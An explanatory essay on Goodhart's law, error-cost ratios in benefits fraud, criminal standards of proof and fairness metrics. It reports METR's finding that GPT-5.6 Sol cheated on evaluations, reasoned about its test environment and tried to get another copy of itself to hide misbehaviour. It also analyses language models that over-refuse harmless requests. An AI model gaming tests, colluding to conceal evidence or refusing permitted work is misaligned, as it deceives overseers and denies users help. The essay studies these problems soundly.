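Trained AI systems can also earn a score in ways the test's designers did not intend. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June on its attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected a higher rate of cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids, than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

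The result depended mainly on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest would put it far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement and relied on other evidence to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR also believes the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. Cheating also occurs outside METR's tests. OpenAI's own documentation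 acknowledges some, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

This evidence covers models that carry out long tasks on a computer, not models that only score benefit claims. A fraud model that outputs one number per claim can't edit the office's records or discourage appeals. But if its developer trained it to reach an error ratio of 10, it could still reach that ratio by adding errors. A system that also wrote the letters and handled the appeals would have all four options.

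### Goodhart's law in four forms

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types. Several can occur at once, so these types don't correspond one-to-one with the office's four options.

A regressional effect can occur without dishonesty. If a measure equals the goal plus some noise, the highest scores will tend to have favourable noise. If auditors examine 1,000 claims at each of 100 large offices with the same true error ratio, a minister who rewards the highest estimate will be rewarding luck. Choosing cases makes the effect worse, because a surgeon who looks for patients who are healthier than their records suggest is looking for favourable noise.

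In an extremal effect, the measure follows the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. In Adamson and Rentschler's example, as the bonus rises from 1.00 to 1.05 times the reprimand, the clearance rate goes up and crime goes down. Somebody who studied only that range would conclude that higher clearance rates mean less crime. Between 1.05 and 1.25, however, crime goes up along with the clearance rate. An office that adds errors to reach a target ratio also leaves the usual range. Until then, the ratio had changed only because the threshold did, so a higher ratio meant more care.

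Causal effects arise when an intervention changes the link between the measure and the goal. One form is metric manipulation, setting the measure directly without affecting the goal. The advisory letters are an example, as is obstructing appeals.

Adversarial effects involve someone else with different aims, such as the managers who want to announce large numbers of frauds. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the regulator's own reward creates the problem. They call these cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The office that flags five honest claimants to lower its ratio from 20 to 10 is doing much the same. An adversary usually works through one of the other effects, so this category describes who is responsible more than how the measure fails.

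### Making the target harder to game

The obvious alternative to rewarding a ratio is to charge the office for the total cost of its errors, at $c = 5$. An extra error of either kind would then always raise the charge, and better software would always lower it.

But the office could still lower its reported cost by relabelling wrongful flags. At setting B, the true cost is 260 units. If the office records 34 wrongful flags as advisory letters, it reports a cost of 60 + 5 × 6 = 90 units, which is less than the 150 units an honest office would report at setting C.

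Charging only for discovered errors also distorts the cost ratio. At the discovery rates used earlier, 60% for wrongful flags and 10% for missed frauds, an office at C is charged 10 + 5 × 6 = 40 units. An office that flags nobody misses 200 frauds, of which auditors find 20, so it is charged 20 units. The office would therefore do best to stop looking for fraud, even though its true costs would rise from 150 units to 200.

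A total cost also leaves out any harm that isn't in the formula. Kleinfeld and Dancig-Rosenberg argue that cost-benefit analysis makes no sense until someone specifies what counts as a benefit, and that it overlooks duties that hold whatever the cost.

Relabelling is harder if somebody outside the office records the errors. In Los Angeles, the police department's own audit concluded that it "did well" at classifying crime in 2014, and that correct recording would have raised the number of serious assaults by 19%. The inspector general recalculated the figure as 23%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD continued to misclassify serious attacks last year, audit finds* (2015). (The auditors may have divided by the wrong total. If the police record 100 assaults and miss 23, the missing ones are 19% of the true total but 23% of the recorded one.)

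An outside recorder depends on what insiders write down. The inspector general could reclassify an assault if the report mentioned a broken bone, but not if the officer had left it out. Better recording can also make an honest department look worse. Recorded serious assaults in Los Angeles rose by 28% in 2014, and the inspector general thought at least some of the further rise in 2015 came from better classification. A police chief whose job depends on the count has a reason to resist such improvements unless somebody also corrects the counts for earlier years.

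The recorder can reduce selection by following everyone who might have needed a decision, not just those who received one. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence of selection there. The finding is encouraging but weak evidence, because those states used less detailed hospital records and their reports may have had little influence on surgeons.

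The overseer can also check cases without saying in advance which ones, so the office can't prepare only those cases. Selecting them at random prevents the office from steering the auditors towards its best work. The rules should stay public, since the office can't follow a standard it doesn't know.

Such checks deter people only if the expected penalty is large enough. In Adamson and Rentschler's model, an overseer who reviews one case in 100 needs a penalty 100 times as large as an overseer who reviews every case. A penalty that size would be very harsh on an officer who had made an honest mistake. It can also discourage officers from patrolling. With the parameters in the table above, an officer who faced only reprimands and earned no bonus would not patrol at all.

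Undisclosed checks may work less well on an AI system that can recognise a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents. If a later model showed far fewer problems, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection, and could not rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the published report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

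## Harms that the two error counts leave out

Suppose an outside recorder finds every error the benefits office makes, and the office cannot relabel or hide any. At setting C the tally is 100 missed frauds and 10 wrongful flags, for a total cost of 150 units at $c = 5$. This total still treats all wrongful flags as equally bad, and it leaves out people the office troubles before deciding correctly, people who wait months for an answer, and people who change their behaviour because of how the office decides.

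### Errors of one type can differ in cost

The office's cost ratio of 5 is based on average hardship. An investigation costs £400, the office values an honest claimant's hardship at £2,600, and catching a fraud saves £600. Suppose half the honest claimants have savings and suffer £200 of hardship, and the other half have none and suffer £5,000. The average is still £2,600. The same tally of ten wrongful flags then means £2,000 of hardship if they all fall on people with savings, and £50,000 if they all fall on people without.

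The four-outcome formula gives $c = 1$ for claimants with savings and $c = 9$ for those without, so the thresholds should be 50% and 90%. If the office applies 83% to everybody, it will pay a claimant with savings whose claim is 70% likely to be fraudulent and flag a claimant without savings whose claim is 85% likely to be, though by its own valuations it should flag the first and pay the second.

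The remedy is to give each case its own costs, as Elkan's bank does when it sets a lower threshold for larger card payments. Somebody then has to estimate the harm in each case. It also means investigating people with savings on weaker evidence, which they may reasonably resent.

### People who are cleared and people who wait

In the benefits office, an honest person under investigation already counts as a false positive. A criminal court's tally is less complete, because it counts acquitting an innocent defendant as a correct decision. Bronsteen and Masur (2015), in *The Overlooked Benefits of the Blackstone Principle*, point out that being charged and acquitted is typically much worse than never being charged, and that some of the burden remains after the acquittal.

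An accuracy target can reward prosecutors for charging innocent people. Suppose a court tries 1,000 defendants and gets 100 verdicts wrong. Prosecutors then charge another 1,000 people, all innocent, on weak evidence, and the court convicts ten of them. The error rate falls from 10% to 5.5%, but ten more innocent people are in prison and 990 others have gone through a needless trial. *Burden of Proof* gives this as one of several anomalies in judging a legal system by its ratio of correct to incorrect outcomes.

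Delay is easy to overlook for the same reason. Suppose the benefits office takes an extra month over every claim and uses the time to reduce the cost of its errors from 150 units to 120. At £600 a unit, this saves £18,000. But all 800 honest claimants wait an extra month. If the wait harms each of them by more than £22.50 on average, the change does more harm than good, even though the measured cost of errors falls.

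### Deterrence and chilling

Kaplow's broader objection in *Burden of Proof* concerns people who never come before a court. The prospect of punishment deters some harmful acts, but because courts can punish people by mistake, it also discourages harmless ones, an effect Kaplow calls **chilling**. A doctor may avoid high-risk patients for fear of a lawsuit, and a company may compete less aggressively for fear of breaking antitrust law.

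In Kaplow's basic model, people act when their private benefit is greater than the expected sanction. Suppose the fine is £1,000 and a court starts accepting slightly weaker evidence. The chance of a fine rises from 30% to 36% for a harmful act and from 2% to 4% for a harmless one. The expected sanction then rises from £300 to £360 for the harmful act and from £20 to £40 for the harmless one. The change deters people who would have gained between £300 and £360 from the harmful act, but it also deters people who would have gained between £20 and £40 from the harmless one.

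If the weaker standard deters 50 harmful acts that would each have cost other people £1,000, society gains roughly 50 × (1,000 − 330) = £33,500. If it also chills 2,000 harmless acts worth about £30 each, society loses £60,000, and the court should have kept the stricter standard. With only 500 chilled acts, the loss would be £15,000, and the weaker standard would be better. The calculation depends on how many people are close to changing their minds. It doesn't use the probability that the defendant is guilty, which is the only probability in the ordinary threshold rule.

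These effects can lower an error count and so look like improvements. Suppose the benefits office moves to setting B, where it flags 5% of honest claims, and 80 of the 800 eligible people stop claiming because they are worried by what they hear. The office will flag 36 honest claims instead of 40 because those 80 people are going without money the state owes them.

Changes in behaviour also explain how a stricter standard of proof can lead to more wrongful convictions. A stricter standard can weaken deterrence, which leads to more crimes. If police investigate after each crime, there are then more investigations and more chances to blame the wrong person. Suppose there are 1,000 crimes a year and 2% of investigations end in a wrongful conviction, for a total of 20. If a stricter standard reduces the rate to 1.5% but crime rises to 1,400, the total is 21. Crime has to rise by more than a third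 to outweigh a fall of a quarter in the rate, which seems a lot to expect from a modest change in the standard. Kaplow claims only that the result is plausible in some settings, and does not argue that present standards are too strict or too lax.

How much this matters depends on the decision. A radiologist's threshold doesn't affect who catches pneumonia, so the ordinary rule works well there. Kaplow likewise treats medical treatment, drug approval and other decisions about future conduct as closer to a direct weighing of benefits and harms. Courts and benefit offices have a harder task because people may decide whether to steal or claim benefits partly by looking at what happened to others. Kaplow acknowledges that the evidence needed to set the best standard for them is not readily available.

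### Does favouring acquittals help the innocent?

Epps's *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* applies a similar argument to Blackstone's principle. Epps argues that we should compare a whole legal system that favours acquittals with one that does not. The usual defence of the principle, that a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal, considers only the individual case. When whole systems are compared, the principle might help innocent defendants less than people assume, or even harm them.

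Lawmakers can deter crime by making punishment either more likely or more severe. If courts acquit more often, lawmakers may lengthen sentences, including those of the innocent people whom courts still convict. Crime may also rise, leading to more arrests and more opportunities for error. And if the public believes that courts almost never convict the innocent, a wrongly convicted person will find it harder after prison to get a job or be believed.

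Epps's political argument starts from the same belief. Voters who cannot imagine being convicted by mistake have little reason to care how courts treat defendants. If they thought they could be wrongly convicted, they might demand better treatment for everyone accused of a crime.

Bronsteen and Masur reply that Epps counts the bad side effects and leaves out the good ones. If the principle leads to longer sentences and broader criminal laws, those also reduce crime, so nobody can say which system would have more crime. The principle also spares some innocent people from being charged, because prosecutors know they would lose the case.

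Bronsteen and Masur's most specific evidence comes from research on happiness. Prisoners adapt to prison, so the tenth year is not nearly as bad as the first. Former prisoners have trouble with work, relationships and chronic illness, and Bronsteen and Masur report that these problems are almost as severe after one year inside as after ten. An innocent person therefore gains much more from avoiding prison than from a shorter sentence.

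Suppose, to use invented numbers, that going to prison at all reduces a person's well-being by 10 units and each year inside reduces it by one more. If a system convicts 100 innocent people and imprisons each for 10 years, they lose 2,000 units in total. If a system that favours acquittals convicts 75 innocent people and imprisons each for 13 years and 4 months, the total time in prison is the same, but they lose 1,750 units. This argument assumes that fewer innocent people go to prison, and Bronsteen and Masur concede in a footnote that it would not necessarily hold if crime rose enough to increase the number of innocent people imprisoned.

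In *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, Johnson also doubts that the principle has the systemic effects Epps describes, and adds that it promotes equality. As Epps summarises the argument, prosecutors would bring more borderline cases if the principle were abandoned. Clients of public defenders, who are already overworked, would then get worse representation, while defendants who could afford a private lawyer would not. A third critic, Laura Appleman, objects that a criminal case sets the state against an individual, and that the burden of any change would fall on people who are already marginalised.

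Epps answered all of them in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, conceding that the original analysis was "incomplete and one-sided", that it had not shown that the principle harms innocent defendants on balance, and that it would be "quite premature" to propose any change to the law. But Epps maintained that Johnson had ignored the possibility that wrongful convictions could rise in number while their rate fell, and that Bronsteen and Masur had measured the effects of prison in a society that already professes Blackstone's principle, where the stigma may be worse. On equality, Epps suggested that prosecutors may now avoid charging rich people because their lawyers are good at raising doubts. A lower standard of proof might expose more rich people to prosecution, though it would expose more poor people too.

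After these concessions, the rest of Epps's argument still matters to anyone setting a cost function. A person can be certain that one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals and still not know which standard of proof is best, because the standard may change the number of cases and the length of sentences. None of the participants measured those changes, so the dispute gives no reason to prefer a different ratio.

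### Laudan's alternative ratio

In *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008), Laudan proposed replacing the error ratio with a comparison between an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime and their risk of becoming the victim of someone whom a court falsely acquitted. This comparison includes the harm to victims of later crimes, who do not appear in the court's records of the earlier case.

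Findley (2018), in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*, sets out and then criticises Laudan's later estimates of the harms. On these estimates, a person who has committed a violent crime will on average commit another 1.2, so a false acquittal causes 1.2 harms. A false conviction causes 2.2, because it harms the innocent person and leaves the real culprit free to commit another 1.2 crimes. The cost ratio is 2.2/1.2, or about 1.8, which gives a threshold of 65%.

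According to Findley, Laudan then wants courts to bring the ratio of false acquittals to false convictions closer to 2 to 1. This confuses cost ratios with error ratios, a mistake DeKay criticised. The comparison of risks has a similar weakness. Suppose a lower standard of proof would add 50 false convictions a year but prevent 100 false acquittals and the 120 violent crimes that would have followed from them. The choice is between 50 false convictions and 120 violent crimes, whatever the total risk of either was beforehand.

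The cost ratio depends heavily on how we weigh wrongful imprisonment against violent crime. Laudan counts years of wrongful imprisonment as one harm, equal to one violent crime. If we thought a wrongful conviction was as bad as five violent crimes, the ratio would be 6.2/1.2, or 5.2, and the threshold would be 84%. If we thought it was as bad as 10.8, the ratio would be Blackstone's ten.

The figures also count the real culprit's later crimes as a harm of the false conviction. But the real culprit is still free if the jury acquits the innocent defendant, so those 1.2 crimes should count against the conviction only if an acquittal would have led the police to reopen the case and catch the right person. If the police never did, the ratio would be 1/1.2 and the threshold would be 45%, so a jury should convict some defendants who were more likely innocent than guilty. Few people would accept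 that, which suggests that a wrongful conviction should count as far more than one harm.

Findley's more basic objection is that nobody knows the rate of either error well enough for this kind of calculation. Findley also doubts that every acquittal of a guilty person is an error, since juries sometimes acquit to reject an unjust law or an abusive prosecution. Findley would rather improve the evidence, which could reduce both errors at once. That would move the whole ROC curve and is a good idea at any cost ratio, but courts would still need a threshold because some cases will remain uncertain.

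### Objectives with something missing

Omitted harms can be large, and improving the score can make them larger. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about when this must happen.

Suppose the office has 90 hours of staff time to divide among finding frauds, protecting honest claimants from wrongful flags, and paying promptly. Each is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours add the most value. The minister scores only the two kinds of error, not promptness.

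| Hours on frauds, honest claimants, promptness | Score (first two) | True total (all three) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 70 | 6.3 | 14.7 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| 45, 45, 0 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

An office that starts with too much time on promptness will at first improve both its score and the true total. Once it reaches equal shares, the score can rise further only if the true total falls. At the highest score, the true total is lower than it was at the start.

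In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person values several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep increasing. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them, and the machine keeps changing the world to increase that objective. Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it slightly to increase an attribute that the objective includes.

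This need not be a disaster. In the table the omitted good falls to zero and the office still produces 13.4 units of value. The main theorem gives conditions under which the true value falls below *any* level we care to name. One is that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The other is that going too far in any direction leads either to something impossible or to something very bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given value must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every value.)

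Suppose the office can build up a backlog, so that promptness can fall below zero. Each unit below zero frees another hour for the other two tasks and subtracts one unit of value. When promptness is −110, the office can spend 100 hours on each scored task, which raises the score to 20 but lowers the true total to −90. When promptness is −310, the score is 28.3 and the true total is −282. The true total keeps falling because each extra hour on the scored tasks adds less value than the one before, while each extra unit of backlog subtracts the same amount.

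If each hour on the scored tasks were always worth two units, the true total would instead keep rising, however large the office let the backlog grow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that their condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so without it some incomplete objectives do not cause this damage.

The theorem ignores some things that limit harm in real offices. A backlog cannot grow forever, and somebody usually notices it growing. Better software can also reduce errors without taking time from other work. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an incomplete target will do in a particular office, but it explains why meeting the target does not show that the harm is small.

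It also suggests two remedies for an overseer. The simpler is to forbid changes to anything the objective omits, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the list is long and partly unknown. The other is to revise the objective as the work goes on, always scoring the attributes where a little more effort would help most. In the table, that means scoring the two kinds of error at first and stopping once all three tasks get 30 hours. Revising the objective works only if the machine does not destroy omitted attributes for no gain, and if it changes things slowly enough for people to react. Without the first assumption, the only plan safe in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately.

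### When choosing harder makes things worse

Omitted harms can also undermine a measure when the overseer only picks the best performers and moves no resources between tasks. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They ask how the average $G$ among the options with the highest $M$ changes as selection becomes stricter.

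Suppose a minister ranks 1,000 offices whose true quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. The scores are accurate except at ten offices, where a mistake in the data adds 200 points. The mistakes are unrelated to quality. If the minister picks the top 100 offices, 90 of them are excellent, and the average quality is about 91. But if the minister picks only the top ten, all of them are offices with mistakes, and their average quality is about 50, no better than choosing at random.

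A few enormous discrepancies cause this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the outcome depends mainly on the *tail* of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly large values become rare. They become rare very quickly in a normal distribution but remain much more common in a power law.

| True goal | Discrepancy | Average goal as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
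| Evenly spread between two limits | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread between two limits | Power law | Rises, then falls back to where it started |
| Negative, with no lower limit | Power law with a thicker tail for worse values of the goal | Eventually falls without limit |

Stricter selection becomes useless in the second row, which they call a weak Goodhart's law, and harmful in the third, which they call a strong one. This is a statistical account of a failure that can occur under several of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms.

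They also offer a rough warning for cases where the discrepancy between the measure and the goal has a thick tail. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than about half the options may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are not universal. In one of their examples, where the goal also has a thick tail, the harm starts only when somebody selects about the best one in four million.

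In the first three rows of the table, the discrepancy is independent of the goal, but that is doubtful for omitted harms. If the ten mistakes in the example all occur in the worst fifth of offices, because badly run offices keep bad records, the top ten will have an average quality of about 10, far worse than a random choice. The last row is an extreme version of this.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence in two further cases. When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, stricter selection keeps improving the goal even if the two are related. In this case, which they call benign, the measure becomes less and less informative about differences among the top options, but choosing by it does no damage.

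They conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are thin, but this is too broad, because the result also needs the condition about variation. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1, and the discrepancy has a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5 with the goal, as might happen if the worst offices exaggerated most. Their formula then implies that the goal falls by a quarter of a point for each point the minister adds to the required score. But such a measure would have been negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so a minister who checked a few offices would have had good reason to reject it.

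In the other case the discrepancy has a thick tail, and the goal falls to its minimum as selection becomes stricter. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is thinner. This is a single example, constructed so that large discrepancies go with low values of the goal. It proves that the relationship between the discrepancy and the goal can matter as much as the thickness of the tail, but not that thinner tails are generally more dangerous.

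For the benefits office, the discrepancy includes the harm that the tally omits. Choosing the offices with the lowest tallies is fairly safe if wrongful flags cause similar hardship everywhere. It is much riskier if a few flags lead to evictions, or if some offices have low tallies because they frighten honest people out of claiming. An overseer could investigate the best-scoring offices first, since any extreme discrepancies are likely to be among them.

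### Language models that refuse harmless requests

A developer who wants a language model to refuse dangerous requests faces the same problem. Refusing a harmless request is a false positive, and complying with a harmful one is a false negative. A safety test that counts only harmful compliance sets $c = 0$, so the threshold is zero and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

Suppose two models each receive 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful:

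| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 4 | 10 |
| Model Y | 2 | 300 |

Y does better on the test. Somebody who counted both errors would prefer Y only if answering a harmful request was at least 145 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That could easily be true if the harmful requests were for help with a weapon, but it would be absurd if they were for rude jokes.

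Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem describes the danger well, since helpfulness is the omitted attribute and a model that refuses everything is as unhelpful as possible. Their main theorem fits less well, because such a model can't become any less helpful. The pressure to refuse also falls mostly on requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a parent's question about how many tablets are dangerous for a child. Refusing a request for a bread recipe hardly improves the safety score, because the request carries almost no risk.

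The experiments on factual questions by Kumaran and colleagues and by Moon suggest that too much caution is easy to produce. GPT-4o often declined to answer even when the stated threshold was very low, and one added line made Moon's small models abstain far more often. A test that counted only wrong answers would not have penalized these abstentions. The experiments show that models can decline too much, but not that one-sided scores cause this, since neither experiment trained models on such a score or involved dangerous requests.

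Counting needless refusals as well would remove the incentive to refuse everything, but the count would have the same gaps as the benefits office's. Refusing the parent's question would count the same as refusing to write a limerick. The count would also exclude responses that technically answer but leave out the useful part, and people who stop asking because they expect a refusal.

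## Equal error ratios for different groups

An office-wide tally of missed frauds and wrongful flags can hide that most of the wrongful flags fall on one group of claimants. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness therefore count errors separately for men and women, or for people of different nationalities, and ask which measures should be equal across groups. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) lists several possibilities, including **treatment equality**, which requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in every group.

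Berk and colleagues explain the name "treatment equality" by saying that the ratio can be a "policy lever". Suppose a developer wants a parole model to have the same error rates for men and women, and gets them by counting a missed future offender as a worse error when the offender is a man. The model then treats men and women differently. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) objects that Berk and colleagues never specify what principle the criterion should serve. This is a little harsh, because the example suggests the principle that a mistake should count equally whoever makes or suffers it. But that principle concerns the cost ratio, while treatment equality measures the error ratio.

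Berk and colleagues use the term "cost ratio" for the observed counts, which hides the difference. In their hypothetical example, 500 women fail on parole and 500 succeed, while 1,000 men fail and 500 succeed. The model misclassifies 40% of the people in each category, so it makes 200 errors of each kind for women, but 400 false negatives and 200 false positives for men. They conclude that a false positive is twice as costly for men, although the groups differ only in how many people fail.

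They then "tune" the model to equalise the ratios, which cuts the false negatives for men to 200 and leaves the false positives at 200. Changing the threshold could not do this. The tuned model catches 80% of the men who fail, up from 60%, with the same false-alarm rate, so it has a better ROC curve.

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) likewise lists treatment equality under the heading "Equal Cost Ratios". (Mayson divides false positives by false negatives, which gives $1/r$.) Its example is a Philadelphia model for forecasting domestic violence, whose users judged a missed arrest ten times as bad as a false alarm. Mayson writes that the developers designed the model to accept ten false positives rather than one more false negative, and "in other words" to produce ten false positives for each false negative. Treating these as equivalent is the confusion between costs and counts that DeKay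 criticised.

A later definition, "cost ratio parity", fits the original reason better. It requires the relative costs of the two errors to be the same for every group (Berk and Kuchibhotla, 2020, *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*).

### Three things that could be equal

Suppose the benefits office serves two groups with the same number of fraudulent claims but different numbers of honest ones.

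| | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 800 | 1,600 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 100 |
| Honest claims flagged | 10 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 91% | 83% |
| Error ratio | 10 | 5 |

An honest claimant runs the same risk in either group, and a fraudster has the same chance of success. The error ratios differ only because the base rates differ. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) is therefore wrong to claim that treatment equality "agrees exactly" with separation, a technical name for equal error rates.

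The decisions in the table are also consistent with a single cost ratio. At $c = 5$ the threshold is 83%, and the flagged claims in the larger group only just reach it. But an equal cost ratio does not guarantee equal error rates. At $c = 6$ the threshold is 86%, so the office should keep flagging claims in the smaller group and flag nobody in the larger one. To keep catching half the frauds in both groups, it would have to treat a wrongful flag as less serious in the larger group than in the smaller one, as the policy lever does.

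People can also disagree about fairness because they want different things to be equal. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica objected that COMPAS, a program that predicts rearrest, had a higher false-alarm rate for black defendants than for white ones. Northpointe, the program's developer, emphasised that the predictions were equally reliable for both groups. As Mayson explains, both findings could be true because black defendants in the data were rearrested at a higher rate. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no model can have equal false-alarm rates, equal miss rates and equally reliable predictions across groups.

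Error ratios can differ widely between groups. Mayson cites a domestic-violence model whose designers made its forecasts of *no* arrest equally reliable for black and white defendants. The model missed 49% of the black defendants who were later arrested and 93% of the white ones, and its false-alarm rates were 24% and 2%. Given base rates of 11% and 6%, the error ratios are about 0.25 misses per false alarm for black defendants and 3 for white ones.

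An equal cost ratio is not always fair either. In *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, Russell (2020) asks whether an error means the same for black people as for white people, given the history of the American justice system. If investigations cause more hardship in one group, the office has a reason to use a higher cost ratio for that group, as it does for claimants without savings.

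### Closing the gap without helping anyone

The office can bring its error ratios of 10 and 5 together in several ways:

| Change | Ratio in both groups | Total cost at $c = 5$ (now 350) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag 10 more honest people in the smaller group | 5 | 400 |
| Pay every fraudulent claim in the larger group, but go on flagging 20 honest people | 10 | 450 |
| Catch 50 more frauds in the smaller group | 5 | 300 |
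| Stop flagging 10 of the honest people in the larger group | 10 | 300 |

Flagging ten more honest people in the smaller group satisfies treatment equality but doesn't help the larger group. It doubles the risk that an honest person in the smaller group is flagged, to 2.5%, which is twice the risk in the larger group.

Requiring equal error rates would rule out that change, but also the other three, including the two improvements. Catching more frauds in only one group makes the detection rates unequal, and wrongly flagging fewer honest people in only one group makes the false-alarm rates unequal.

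Other equality criteria can do damage too. Mayson describes a study in which Berk adjusted juvenile-justice data so that a model would predict rearrest for violence at the same rate for black and white juveniles. The model then missed 98% of rearrests for violence among black juveniles and 92% among white juveniles. Such rearrests were more common among black juveniles, and most violent crime is between people of the same race, so Mayson argues that black victims would bear more of the harm from the missed cases.

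### A separate threshold for each group

In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed equalising error rates without retraining the model, by choosing a different threshold for each group. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) examines the drawbacks of this method.

Each group has its own ROC curve. If the curves cross, the office can match the groups' error rates by setting each group's threshold at the crossing point. But that point may offer a poor trade-off, and the curves may meet only where the office flags nobody or everybody. In that case the office has better evidence about one group than about the other. Under Hardt, Price and Srebro's method, the office then chooses at random between two thresholds for the group it has better evidence about, which makes that group's error rates as bad as the other's.

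Suppose the office can catch half the frauds in one group while flagging 1.25% of honest claimants, but must flag 5% of honest claimants to catch half the frauds in a second group, where the evidence is poorer. It can equalise the rates by tossing a coin to decide one in every 13 claims from the first group. If that group has 200 fraudulent and 800 honest claims, the office still catches 100 frauds but now flags 40 honest people instead of 10, and nobody in the second group benefits. Philosophers call this complaint against equality the **levelling-down objection**.

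Weerts and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes help the disadvantaged group. If an employer has a fixed number of interviews, wrongly rejecting an applicant from one group leaves a place for someone from another. But misdiagnosing more patients in one group doesn't make anyone else healthier.

Even without coin tosses, separate thresholds mean that two people who are equally likely to have committed fraud can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. An equal cost ratio leads instead to what Mayson calls a single-threshold rule, provided that the probabilities are calibrated in each group. If they are not, equal treatment may require separate thresholds. Weerts and colleagues give the example of appraisal scores that understate the ability of everyone in one group by about the same amount. A lower cut-off for that group then holds everyone to the same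 standard of actual ability.

Berk and Kuchibhotla try to avoid levelling down by training a model only on white offenders and applying it to everyone. They aim to make black offenders better off without making any white offender worse off. They acknowledge that the model might underestimate black offenders' risk of arrest if the police go on treating them differently. Their comparison also leaves out crime victims, who could be worse off if the model missed more dangerous people.

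### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city gave its code and documents to journalists and ran tests for them on data it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) sets out the results.

The model, Smart Check, scored each application using 15 pieces of information, which did not include the applicant's gender or ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher success rate and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

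To measure bias, it chose the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of *all* applicants in their group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Other measures gave different pictures of the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
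| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Error ratio (calculated from the other figures) | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the city's measure, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city's measure also has the weakness of including people who did warrant investigation. Even if the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who did not warrant investigation would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

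The city then changed the weights on the training cases. For people with a non-Western nationality, it gave more weight to applications that had not warranted investigation and less to those that had. It did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. In effect, it trained the model with a higher cost ratio for non-Western applicants. They had been almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged. This gap nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

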